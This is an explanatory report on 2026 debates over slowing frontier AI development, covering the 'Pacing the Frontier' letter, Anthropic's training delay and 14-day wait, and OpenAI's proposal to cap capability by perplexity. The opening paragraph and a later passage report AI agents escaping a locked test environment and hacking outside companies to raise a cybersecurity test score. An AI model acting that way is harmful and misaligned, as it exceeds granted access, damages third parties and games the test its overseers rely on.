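The question became more urgent in July 2026. On the 21st, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,200 by the next day.

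The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development, in case that becomes necessary, but it does not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argues that no single company or country can slow things down alone. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, expressed the hope of working with other labs "and the open-source community".

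In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. That may be too gloomy a description of labs that would sincerely slow down if their rivals did, because they mainly need proof that the others are complying. But a developer that does not share their fears would have every reason to continue, and proof that everyone else was holding back would only make racing more attractive.

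Some developers did not share them. Days before the pacing letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter supporting open weights. Willison (2026) quoted its argument that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. He was surprised that it also supported distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Meta's own leaders disagreed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter on the day Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the rival labs' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

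"Pacing the Frontier" does not yet require anything of a developer outside any eventual agreement. Its signatories are employees, who cannot bind even their own companies. But it is aimed at governments, the only parties that could compel an unwilling developer to take part.

#### Going first, a little

On 30 November, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, to prevent a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one.

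*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed earlier in the essay. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition constrains the company, which was prepared to do alone less than a quarter of what it thought worth doing. Amodei also wants Congress to impose rules on all frontier companies, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

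These restraints also differ in kind from OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, which was meant to keep the model from the public. A waiting period on internal research applies before anyone outside the lab has the model, and it addresses a danger that a ban on publication would not address.

#### A limit based on perplexity

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and presents the limits as compatible with doing so. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal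 does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

It therefore places no enforceable duty on outsiders or participants. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had some record of stopping. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after another agent escaped. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind.

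The suggested yardstick is perplexity, the measure by which researchers had judged the copies of GPT-2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures the week before and proposed that labs adopt common limits based on them and on other measurements. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\ln(\text{perplexity})$$

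A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of about 3.0. Lower loss generally means a more capable model, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss that labs agree not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The published figures describe a model after its first stage of training, on text. They leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A cap on loss would push labs to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment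 problems.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, so a limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have let o3 through. Lorica also relays Anthropic's point that labs held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, and then advance faster when the limit rose.

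Labs that wanted to hold one another to a common limit would also need a common test, so they would have to share their test text and how they prepare it. The Brown students had been unable to get this kind of detail from OpenAI. A lab outside the agreement would have no obligation to share its figures, and if it kept them private, rivals could only estimate where it stood from the models it released.

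Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company disclose more than a loss test would show. Anthropic would report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how it divides its computing power. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an inspector to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a lab waited 14 days than to confirm that its safeguards are sufficient.

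Developers outside an agreement also limit how long it could last. According to the 2026 estimates, the best open-weight models were about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the leading labs stopped at a limit and everyone else continued at the same speed, an outsider would reach that limit in the same three to seven months. The labs would then have to resume or give up their lead. Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than that gap, which may be why it could risk going first.

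The followers might slow down if they had fewer new methods to learn from and no better models to distil, so the margin could be longer. A law of the kind Amodei wants would remove the competition between American labs, but it would not by itself bind Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot.
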